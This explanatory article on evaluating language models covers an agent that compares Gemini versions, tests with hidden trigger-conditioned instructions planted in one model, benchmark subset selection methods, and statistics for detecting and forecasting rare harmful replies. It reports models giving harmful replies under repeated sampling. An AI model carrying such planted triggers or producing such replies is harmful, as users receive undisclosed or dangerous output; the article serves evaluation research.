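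Fifty runs on pairs of real Gemini models produced nearly 50 findings per pair, and the ones the team spot-checked held up. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male heroes and often named them Elias Thorne. Gemini 3 Flash could also write text of exactly 41 characters, which Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to do. Few users would ask for that, so a random sample of conversations might well miss the difference.

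The team also tested the agent on cases where they knew the right answer. The first test compared a model with itself, and Google DeepMind describes the rate of false findings as low. It needs to be very low, because even a 5% rate would produce two or three false findings in 50 runs. An agent that reads results as they come in can also stop when they happen to look convincing, and an ordinary significance test doesn't account for this. E-values do, and the team expects that using separate agents to propose and check each hypothesis would also help.

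For the next test, one of two otherwise identical models received a hidden instruction to reply in French, avoid the letter "e" or use British spelling. The instruction applied only when the prompt met a condition called the trigger. The team tried seven triggers, which differed in how many of the seeds met them.

| Trigger | Seeds that fit |
|---|---|
| Prompt is in English | 50 |
| Prompt has fewer than 30 words | 50 |
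| Prompt gives a direct command | 34 |
| Prompt contains a number | 22 |
| Prompt has quotation marks around some text | 6 |
| Prompt mentions an animal | 4 |
| Prompt contains a spelling mistake | 0 |

A finding earned half a point for the exact behaviour and half for the exact trigger, or a quarter of a point for a narrower version of either. The agent often solved the problem fully or in part. In one run it reported that a model answered prompts of up to about 175 characters in French and longer ones in English, which is close to the true limit of 30 words. In another it worked out that quotation marks made the model avoid the letter "e". When the trigger was spelling mistakes, one run reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?" and scored zero. No seed contained a spelling mistake, so the agent would have had to think of adding one.

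Overall, the agent identified behaviours more reliably than triggers. Google DeepMind cautions that this may be due to the behaviours and triggers it chose. But one would also expect this from a short search, since a single reply in French reveals the behaviour, while finding the trigger means ruling out every other feature of the prompt.

To test whether access to the original model helped, the team gave a nearly identical agent only the altered model. They used subtler changes, such as making replies about 10% longer or switching the indentation of Python code. The agent with both models almost always did better. In one case, it found that one model indented code by four spaces and the other by two. The agent with one model reported that all the dogs and cats in the altered model's stories were called Barnaby. That may well be true, but without the original model, the agent couldn't tell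 whether the quirk was new.

The agent also failed to find the gender assumption in the fine-tuned Gemma, although it could have asked about wedding clothes at any time. It did find that the model wrote shorter replies with less formatting and no longer said it was an AI in emergencies. The differences the team spot-checked seemed real, and Kempf and colleagues had also noticed the shorter replies. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, because fine-tuning had changed much more than the intended trait. That explanation is reasonable, but real updates also change many things at once. Each run ends when the agent has confirmed one difference, so it can stop at a conspicuous change before finding a subtle one. Telling the agent to ignore differences found in earlier runs might reduce the problem.

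### From a finding to a rate

Suppose the agent reports that a new model avoided the letter "e" in 15 of 15 replies to prompts with quotation marks, and that the old model never did. This is good evidence that the difference exists. How often users will see it also depends on how many of them use quotation marks:

prevalence = (share of requests with the trigger) × (rate of the behaviour when the trigger is present)

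assuming that the behaviour never occurs without the trigger. If 12% of requests contain quotation marks, as 6 of the 50 seeds did, the prevalence could be as high as 12%. If only 1% do, it cannot exceed 1%. The agent's 15 replies would look the same in either case. They are also an imperfect guide to the second factor, because the agent wrote the prompts and may have chosen ones that make the behaviour especially likely.

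Weighting cannot correct this, because nobody knows the chance that an agent will write a particular prompt. Counting how many of the 50 runs report the same difference does not help either, because the count depends on the seeds and on how easy the difference is to notice.

To estimate how common the behaviour is, the evaluator can instruct a grader to look for it in both models' replies to a random sample of real requests. Counting the tables in the two Gemini versions' replies to WildChat prompts is one example. If the sample contains no cases, the agent's finding still stands, but the behaviour is probably rare among such requests. An agent run that reports no difference is much weaker evidence than one that reports a difference, because ten turns cover very few of the prompts a user might send.

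## Whether careful selection beats a random draw

An evaluator who can run only part of a large collection can always draw the items at random. Random sampling needs no past results, clustering or trained predictor, and the standard error indicates roughly how far off the estimate may be. A condensed subset, or a set of items on which models disagree, is worth building only if it does better than a random draw of the same size. Papers that propose selection methods usually report the methods' average error or how well they preserve the ranking of many models, but neither measure shows whether a subset can distinguish two particular models.

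### Which pairs of models a subset can rank

In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) checked how often a subset of a benchmark ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They grouped the pairs by the gap between the two models' full-benchmark scores, because a subset will seldom misrank models 20 points apart but can easily misrank models 1 point apart. The minimum detectable ability difference is the smallest gap at which the subset ranks at least 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

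One study compared four selection methods, including Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, with two kinds of random sampling. It used past results of 366 models on MMLU and of 470 models on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH and the science test GPQA. In each of 50 trials, it divided the models at random into source models (usually 300) and target models.

With 10 items, no method could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, or less than 6 points apart on BBH. Anchor Points did best at this size. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20. Selection clearly beats random sampling here, but few evaluators need a test to rank models that far apart.

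Selection's lead over random sampling shrinks as the subset grows. At about 250 items, random sampling was competitive with selection on the three larger benchmarks, and all the methods could rank models 2 points apart. At 1,000 items, Anchor Points did worst, probably because its groups had become uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the groups contained a single item, while the largest tenth contained half of all the items. The results on 100 of the 1,000 kept items therefore determined half of a model's estimated score.

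Models of the same size tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank. Yauney and colleagues looked separately at 32 models with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to meet the 80% standard, and 51% of the pairs differed by 5 points or less. Even with 1,000 items, 21% of the pairs were too close for most methods to meet it. A subset that misses the standard can still rank a pair correctly more often than not. But successive versions of one chatbot may well be within 5 points of each other, so 25 items would be a poor basis for choosing between them.

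### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

Yauney and colleagues drew their source and target models from the same pool, but a developer's new model is usually better than the ones before it. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks in both situations. Each method estimated a target model's score on the whole benchmark from that model's results on 50 items. In one test, they split the models into source and target groups at random. In the other, the source models were the weaker half and the target models were the top 30%.

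The table gives the average error of six of the methods, in percentage points.

| Method | Random split | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

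With a random split, regression on random items did better than Anchor Points or tinyBenchmarks. The regression learns from the source models how results on the 50 items relate to the full score. Its advantage over the plain average comes entirely from prediction, since both use random items. Searching 10,000 random sets for the best one lowered the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. Most of the reduction in error in the DISCO results also came from the predictor.

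With stronger new models, the same regression had about three times the error of a plain average. It had been fitted to predict weak models' scores from 50 results, and probably pulled its estimates for strong models back towards the scores in that data. The accuracy of the tinyBenchmarks estimate fell much less, but it lost its advantage. This is a severe test, because developers usually have some recent models to fit to. The errors for a typical update probably fall between those in the two columns.

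AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that still beat the plain average overall. It did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, with an average reduction in error of 12.6%. It uses the target model's own 50 results to fit a regression that predicts its result on any item from the source models' results on that item. If the model has answered n of N items, the estimate is

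(average result on tested items) + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for untested items − average prediction for tested items)

Suppose a model gets 60% of 50 random items right. The regression predicts 58% for those items and 54% for the rest of a large benchmark. The sampled items seem slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate drops by about 4 points, to 56%. A useless regression would tend to predict about the same for both groups and leave the estimate near 60%. A poor predictor therefore does little harm, because it only adjusts the measured average.

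Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also conclude that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many items. Their averages support this for stronger new models, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 gave 4.0, but not for the random split, where 100 random items gave 3.3 points and regression on the best set of 50 gave 2.7.

### Why one unlucky draw misleads about every model

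The main weakness of random sampling is the occasional bad draw. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, trace much of this risk to the similarity between models, which tend to find the same items hard. If 100 random questions happen to be easier than the rest of the benchmark, nearly every model will score too high on them. Ling and colleagues call the average error across the models the common shift. Its standard deviation is

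s = c(k) · σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), with c(k) = √((N − k)/(k(N − 1)))

Here k is the number of items drawn from a total of N, and M is the number of models. σ is the standard deviation of one model's results across items, and ρ is the correlation between two models' results on the same items. The formula treats σ as the same for every model and ρ as the same for every pair, which was a reasonable approximation on most of the benchmarks tested.

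Suppose the benchmark has 10,000 items and the evaluator draws 100, so that c(k) is 0.0995. A model that gets half the items right has σ = 0.5. If ρ is 0.3 and there are many models, the term (1 − ρ)/M is close to zero, and

s = 0.0995 × 0.5 × √0.3 ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7 percentage points. Testing more models on the same 100 items would not reduce this, because they would all share the same lucky or unlucky draw. If their results were uncorrelated, the shift averaged over 100 models would be only 0.5 points.

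For a comparison between two models, however, the common shift does not matter. In this theory, the error in one model's score is

E = c(k) · σ · (√ρ · G + √(1 − ρ) · Z)

where G and Z are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. G has the same value for every model, while each model has its own Z. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes G. The standard deviation of what remains is c(k) · σ · √(2(1 − ρ)), or about 5.9 points in the example. It would be 7.0 points if the two models had answered separate random sets of 100, so this is the benefit of pairing again.

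The remaining 5.9 points come from items that suit one model better than the other, and choosing a set of average difficulty does not reduce them. With these 100 items, two models' true scores would have to differ by about 5 points for an 80% chance of ranking them correctly. Yauney and colleagues found a similar gap for tinyBenchmarks on BBH, where 100 items could reliably rank models 4 points apart.

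Their results also show that a method can be bad at estimating scores but good at ranking models. With 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points had a larger average error than random sampling but could distinguish models whose scores were closer together. This can happen because overestimating two models by the same 5 points leaves their order unchanged.

### BestRand

Ling and colleagues designed a method called BestRand to avoid draws with a large common shift. It samples sets at random but rejects those that look unrepresentative when checked with a few probe models, which can be models that need little compute.

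1. Draw a random pool of items, four times the size of the subset wanted, and run five probe models on it.
2. Calculate each probe model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random candidate subsets from the pool and calculate each probe model's average on each of them.
4. Keep the candidate whose averages are closest to those of the pool, and run the target models on that subset alone.

The third step needs no more answers, since the probes have already answered everything in the pool. The target model's score is its plain average on the chosen subset.

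The probes can correct only for differences in difficulty that also affect them. If the probes' results explain a share R² of the variation in how hard items are for the models generally, even perfect matching leaves a common shift of s√(1 − R²). With R² = 0.75, the 2.7 points in the example would fall to about 1.4.

Ling and colleagues tested the method on 70 benchmarks, of which 44 contained text tasks, 16 involved images and 10 tested agents. The table gives the average error in percentage points for subsets of 2%, 10% and 50% of a benchmark. The results for images were similar to those for text.

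| Method | Text, 2% | Text, 10% | Text, 50% | Agents, 2% | Agents, 10% | Agents, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 | 13.32 | 5.48 | 1.82 |
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 | 12.35 | 7.84 | 5.34 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 13.10 | 5.96 | 2.27 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 | 11.94 | 4.82 | 1.56 |

Random sampling did about as well as tinyBenchmarks or better in most columns. Anchor Points beat random sampling only on the smallest agent subsets. But every selection method had five source models to learn from, far fewer than the 300 that Yauney and colleagues usually supplied. When Ling and colleagues provided hundreds or thousands of source models, the best of the older methods matched BestRand. The table is therefore better evidence about new benchmarks with few past results than about selection in general.

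With a 10% subset, BestRand reduced the average error on text by about a sixth, though the reduction ranged from 3% on GPQA to 37% on HellaSwag. The method did more to prevent bad draws. Ling and colleagues counted how often each method's error exceeded the average for random sampling, and how often it was as large as in the worst 30% of random draws. BestRand was about half as likely to exceed these limits as its three closest competitors, including random sampling.

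To choose a 10% subset, BestRand has five probe models each answer 40% of the benchmark, which adds up to two full runs. An evaluator comparing only two models could use the same number of answers to run both on the entire benchmark, with no sampling error. On text, a random sample of about 13.5% of the items could also match the average error of BestRand's 10% subset. BestRand makes sense when the probes take much less compute to run than the target models, or when the evaluator will use the subset many times.

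BestRand ranked models hardly any better than random sampling did. On text benchmarks sampled at 10%, the rank correlation with the full results was 0.904 for BestRand and 0.903 for random sampling. This is expected in theory, because the error BestRand removes cancels anyway when models are compared. The method is useful for estimating each model's own score, but it adds almost nothing when the only question is which of two models is better.

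### A model that fails on the items left out

In the earlier example with six items and models A to D, the weighted subset of items 1, 4 and 6 gave too high a score to a new model that failed two of the dropped items. Suppose model F fails all three dropped items (2, 3 and 5) and passes the rest. Its true score is 3/6, but the subset gives it 6/6. The evaluator couldn't detect the fault from this result, and every later version with the same fault would also pass.

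There are 20 ways to draw three of the six items at random, and only one of them avoids all of F's failures. A random draw therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one. Any single draw gives only a rough estimate of F's failure rate, but the estimates average 3/6, the true rate, over all 20 draws.

BestRand keeps most of this protection. If it used models A to D as probes and considered all 20 sets, 12 sets would tie for the closest match. Only one of those 12 consists of items 1, 4 and 6, so the chance of missing F's fault completely would be 1 in 12. Each of the six items appears in some of the 12 sets, whereas the fixed subset permanently excludes three items.

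Model F is an extreme case, because there is no particular reason for a real fault to occur only on the discarded items. But a fault is more likely to be missed if the selection rule favours typical items or discards those on which past models hardly differed. Weights can also exaggerate a fault. A model that failed only on item 1 would have a true score of 5/6 but an estimated score of 3/6, because item 1 also stands in for items 2 and 3.

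Zhang, Dorner and Hardt looked for this effect in real models. They measured the similarity of two models by how often both were right or both were wrong on the same item, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. For almost every method except random sampling, the error tended to be larger for target models that were less similar to the source models. This was true even of AIPW, whose predictions are worse for unfamiliar models. On the image benchmark ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than random sampling with 100, but random sampling was better for the least similar models. Those models matter more than the average to an evaluator looking for abnormal behaviour.

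Ling and colleagues also tried choosing items with older models and testing on newer ones. With 20% of the items, the average error was 2.0 points for random sampling, 2.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 1.7 for BestRand. tinyBenchmarks was also slightly behind random sampling without the change in models, so these results are weak evidence of the change's effect. A new generation of ordinary models may also resemble the previous one far more than F resembles A to D.

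Pairing also helps less with an unusual model. If the correlation between its results and the reference model's were 0 instead of 0.3, the standard deviation of the difference in the earlier example would rise from 5.9 points back to 7.0. The estimate of the difference would be less precise but still unbiased.

### Where selection still pays

The case for using past results is strongest when the evaluator can test a model on very few items. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) place models on a kind of map, where models that answer similar questions in similar ways are close together. They then predict a new model's score from the scores of its neighbours. They tested this with 93 models on 18 tasks from HELM, a large suite of benchmarks.

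With one question per task, the average error was 29.2 points for the plain sample score and 13.7 for the prediction. With eight questions per task, the plain score was better, at 9.2 points against 10.9, although an ensemble reduced the error to 7.3. On a second suite, with 16 tasks and 45 models, the prediction was still better at eight questions, at 6.0 points against 8.1. Here too, the reduction in questions comes from better prediction, and a model that answers unlike any earlier one has no similar models to predict from.

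Tests of agents often use very few tasks. In the study by Yauney and colleagues, random sampling caught up with careful selection at 250 items. That is most of the 361 tasks in the version of OSWorld that Ling and colleagues used, and more than the 89 in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. But selection cannot make an estimate from a handful of tasks precise. With 2% of the items, BestRand reduced the average error on agent benchmarks only from 13.3 points to 11.9.

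Selection also suits routine checks during development, because a model usually changes little from one day to the next and the old patterns are likely to hold. Yauney and colleagues accept that 10 well-chosen items are enough to tell roughly how good a model is. A developer could use such a subset every day and draw a fresh random sample before a release, when an unfamiliar fault would matter most.

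All four studies measure accuracy or success at tasks, and none tests whether selection helps to find misbehaviour. Selection would probably help less with that than with measuring accuracy. Suppose ten source models each misbehaved on one item in 1,000. At least 99% of the items would then have identical records, showing no misbehaviour by any model. A method that clusters items by past results could not tell these items apart, yet a new kind of misbehaviour would most likely appear among them.

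## How large a test dataset must be to show a rare behaviour

The simplest way to reduce the risk of missing a new kind of misbehaviour is to test more items. The rarer the behaviour, the more items are needed, and comparing two models takes far more items than seeing the behaviour once.

### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose a behaviour appears in a share p of replies, and the evaluator draws n independent items at random and collects one reply to each. Each reply lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n lack it is

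(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

where the approximation holds for small p. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so about 3/p items give a 95% chance of at least one case. For a rate of 0.003%, that is 100,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would need 30 million, and has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1 million.

By the same arithmetic, if none of n items shows the behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all 520 could still comply with up to 0.57% of such requests, or one in 174. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for counting documents that match a description, uses an upper limit of 2.3/n because it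 accepts a 10% risk instead of 5%.

Finding no examples of a behaviour in a test is stronger evidence about common behaviours than about rare ones. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, 520 replies with no harm are about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it hardly helps the evaluator decide between them.

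A single case may also go unnoticed, especially if nobody knows what to look for. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour not on their list. They assumed that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one. The lowest rate they could then claim to detect was 0.003%, or about 20 cases on average in 700,000 conversations. A sample one-seventh the size would be enough to see a single case at that rate. They found no new kinds, but the audit's only known success involved a more common behaviour.

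All these figures assume independent items. If a set contains 25 variants of each prompt and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 100,000 prompts give roughly as much information as 29,000 independent ones. Kaur treats this conversion as an approximation when the count is zero, but clustering always makes a zero count more likely.

### What a random subset loses

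Suppose 50 of the 1,000,000 items in a collection trigger a behaviour every time. In a random subset of 10,000 items, each of the 50 has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that the subset contains none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For a subset of 60,000, it is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%.

The share of the collection that an evaluator must keep to show a rare behaviour depends on how many items trigger it, not on the size of the collection. If 50 items trigger it, a random 6% of the collection has a 95% chance of including at least one. For the same chance, the evaluator must keep 45% if five items trigger it and 95% if only one does. A random 10% subset can therefore estimate a model's overall score well and still miss every example of a fault that the full collection would reveal.

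### Telling two rates apart

Suppose an old model shows a behaviour in 2 of every 10,000 replies and a new one in 3. About 15,000 replies from the old model would probably include at least one case, but showing that the new model is worse takes many more. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, each model must give about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

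independent replies, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Here n is roughly 390,000. The expected counts are then 78 and 117, a gap of 39, and chance alone typically moves the gap by 14. With 10,000 replies per model, the expected gap is one case and chance typically moves it by more than two.

The table compares the two tasks for several rates.

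| Rate | Replies for a 95% chance of one case | Replies per model to tell the rate from half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.7 million |

Some of the changes between OpenAI's releases were too small to confirm with its samples. Unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 5.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 3.7 for GPT-5.4. Confirming a change of that size would take about 4 million replies from each model, but Williams and colleagues had only about 200,000 conversations from one and 700,000 from the other. So a forecast that gets the direction of such a change wrong has not necessarily failed.

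Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, where the new model misbehaves on every prompt where the old one did, plus one more in every 10,000, about 78,000 shared prompts would be enough to distinguish a rate of 2 per 10,000 from 3 per 10,000. When a prompt triggers the behaviour only occasionally, the two models will seldom both show it when each replies once, so sharing prompts helps little.

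### More items or more replies to each

An evaluator who can collect 10,000 replies could use 10,000 items once each or 1,000 items ten times each. Suppose one item in 1,000 can trigger the behaviour, and does so in a tenth of the replies to it. The first plan has a 63% chance of showing at least one case and the second has 48%, because a set of 1,000 items often contains no triggering item at all. For a fixed number of replies, using new items is never worse than repeating old ones for seeing a behaviour at least once, and the two are equally good only if every item is equally likely to trigger it.

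Collecting several replies to each prompt makes sense when few prompts are suitable, as with the 57 WildChat prompts that might have brought out Gemma's assumption about its user's gender. It is also necessary for questions about particular prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 replies to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and took the majority as the model's usual response. A single reply agreed with that usual response for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three replies agreed with it for 95%.

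Three replies are far too few to show that a model will never help with a request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round refusals. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

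Such figures depend on what the evaluator counts. Kaur's example is a test from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, with 328 prompts and five replies to each. Four prompts, or 1.2%, produced at least one reply that was worse than a standard refusal (95% interval 0.3% to 3.1%). But users receive individual replies, and the card does not give the number of bad replies among the 1,640. There could have been between 4 and 20, so the rate per reply was between 0.2% and 1.2%.

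When measuring a rate, repeating each item helps less if more of the variation comes from differences between items. On a programming benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between a model's results on repeated attempts at the same problem. Even unlimited repeats would leave a fraction of the variance equal to the correlation, so they could remove at most 41% of the variance for the model with the lowest correlation and 5% for the model with the highest.

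Repeating each task can help much more when the models being compared are similar. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error of the difference as the randomness in the answers did. Averaging 36 answers per task would have cut the standard error by about three quarters. The two results are compatible because pairing cancels much of the variation between tasks but not the randomness in individual answers.

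### False alarms

As a behaviour gets rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of a grader's flags. Suppose 10 of 100,000 replies show the behaviour, and the grader catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 110 replies, about 100 of them false alarms, so the measured rate will be about eleven times the true rate.

False alarms make a difference between models harder to detect, even if both models have the same false-alarm rate. If the new model shows the behaviour in 20 replies per 100,000, the expected numbers of flags per 100,000 replies are 110 and 120. The gap is still 10, but chance variation in the false alarms can easily hide it. With a perfect grader, about 235,000 replies per model would give 80% power to tell the two rates apart. With this grader, the same power requires about 1.8 million replies per model, unless the grader makes the same mistakes on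 both models' replies to a prompt.

The easiest remedy is to have a person read the flagged replies, which in this example means 110 replies instead of 100,000. This removes false alarms but cannot recover cases the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of the cases, the evaluator needs 6/p items instead of 3/p for a 95% chance of a flagged case. Adding items does not correct a grader's idiosyncrasies; in the analysis in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), only adding graders does.

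False alarms also accumulate over repeated replies. If a grader wrongly flags one reply in 10,000, and each request gets 10,000 replies, about 63% of requests will have at least one false flag. Such errors probably don't account for most of the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, because for 82% of the requests the same grader flagged none of the 10,000 replies from another model, Olmo 3 7B.

### Oversampling the risky part of a collection

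Williams and colleagues suggest studying rarer failures with stratified sampling, which means drawing more heavily from the conversations most likely to produce them and then correcting for the bias this introduces.

Suppose a classifier that takes little compute to run marks 10,000 of the 1,000,000 items as risky, and these include 40 of the 50 items that trigger the behaviour. The evaluator draws 5,000 items from the risky group and 5,000 from the rest. On average, the sample contains 20 triggering items from the risky group, and the chance that it contains none is negligible. A simple random sample of 10,000 items would miss all 50 triggering items 61% of the time.

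Inverse weighting makes the estimated overall rate correct on average, but the estimate from a single draw can be far off. The true rate here is 50 per million. About 95% of draws include none of the ten triggering items outside the risky group and typically give an estimate of 40 per million, while most of the others give about 238 per million.

Oversampling also makes unexpected failures outside the risky group harder to find. The chance of sampling at least one of those ten items is about 5%, compared with 10% for a simple random sample. If the 5,000 items from outside that group show no cases, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the rate there, or about 590 triggering items. Oversampling is therefore good for finding kinds of failure the evaluator already suspects, but poor for showing that failures are rare overall.

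### Forecasting from the highest-risk items

A prompt that produced an acceptable reply may still produce a bad one if it is run again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to predict failures that have not yet occurred. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply shows the behaviour. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a small test to the highest probability in a much larger deployment.

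If p is a query's elicitation probability, its score is ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail approximately follows

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

so the researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 2/3. One query in 10,000 should then exceed about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would probably have shown nothing.

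In the main experiment, a model generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, the forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

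Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, a probability the developer can calculate directly from the model. An evaluator who sees only replies must sample each query many times. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 100 to 500 replies per query. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

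The forecast also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, that the tail stays straight, and that the test includes the kinds of query with the highest risk. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the last assumption can fail. In one experiment, 0.32% of the prompts used to try to extract a password from a model were especially effective. By the formula for seeing nothing, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 891 will probably include some. If the test includes none, the line describes only the weaker attacks.

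They also tried the forecast on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, with the risk score based on the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its tail is easier to forecast, but an evaluator comparing finished models cannot do this.

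### Estimating a prompt's risk with fewer replies

If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, measuring its risk by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of replies. Angell and colleagues reduce this with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by how much less likely it was under the original. For k replies, the estimate is

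(1/k) Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and Q(x) is the altered model's. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the original was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling of 500 replies would have a 95% chance of showing nothing.

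On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted replies generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader. They tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. The evaluator must also know which behaviour to make more common, so the method cannot discover behaviours the evaluator has not listed. The tail forecast has the same limitation because it needs a risk score for a particular behaviour.

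A precise estimate of how often one wording produces a behaviour may be a poor guide to the rate for another wording. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply about once in 8 million times. For one of 25 ordinary rewordings of the question, the estimated chance was 28%. Sampling the original wording more often would not have revealed this, so the evaluator still needs a variety of items.

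Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 rewordings to accurately predict the highest risks among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request appeared in both parts.

### Triggers that the collection does not contain

Williams and colleagues used a collection that excludes conversations with attached files. If a model misbehaves only when it reads an attachment, no sample from that collection will show it, however large. Oversampling cannot help, because no stratum contains an attachment. The tail forecast cannot help either, because it extends a line through the scores of other kinds of request. Importance sampling also fails, because it makes rare replies more common without changing the prompts.

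Searching for inputs outside the collection, as a diffing agent does, may still miss rare triggers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small language models. For the rarest events, existing methods that search through input texts often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero. The paper's new method samples the model's internal activity instead of its inputs and returns zero less often. It still relies on activity recorded from a chosen distribution of inputs, so the risk could be very different for other kinds of input.

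Kaur makes the same point about the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for the distribution from which the evaluator drew the items. If 1% of real requests include an attachment and the collection has none, a model could fail on all of those requests and still pass the test, however many items the test contains.

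## What happens when the collection is unlike real use

A collection that contains every kind of request can still underestimate how often a model misbehaves. This happens if conversations in which the model misbehaves are even somewhat less likely to be collected than others. Adding more conversations from the same source then makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this bias.

### Why size does not help

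Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much this kind of selection costs. Suppose a dataset contains a share f of a population. Let ρ be the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the dataset and having the answer of interest. The error of the dataset's average is then exactly

ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. In a random sample ρ is zero on average, and the larger the population, the closer it stays to zero. When people or records select themselves, nothing keeps ρ that small.

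The effective sample size is the size of the random sample that would have the same typical error. It is approximately

n_eff ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

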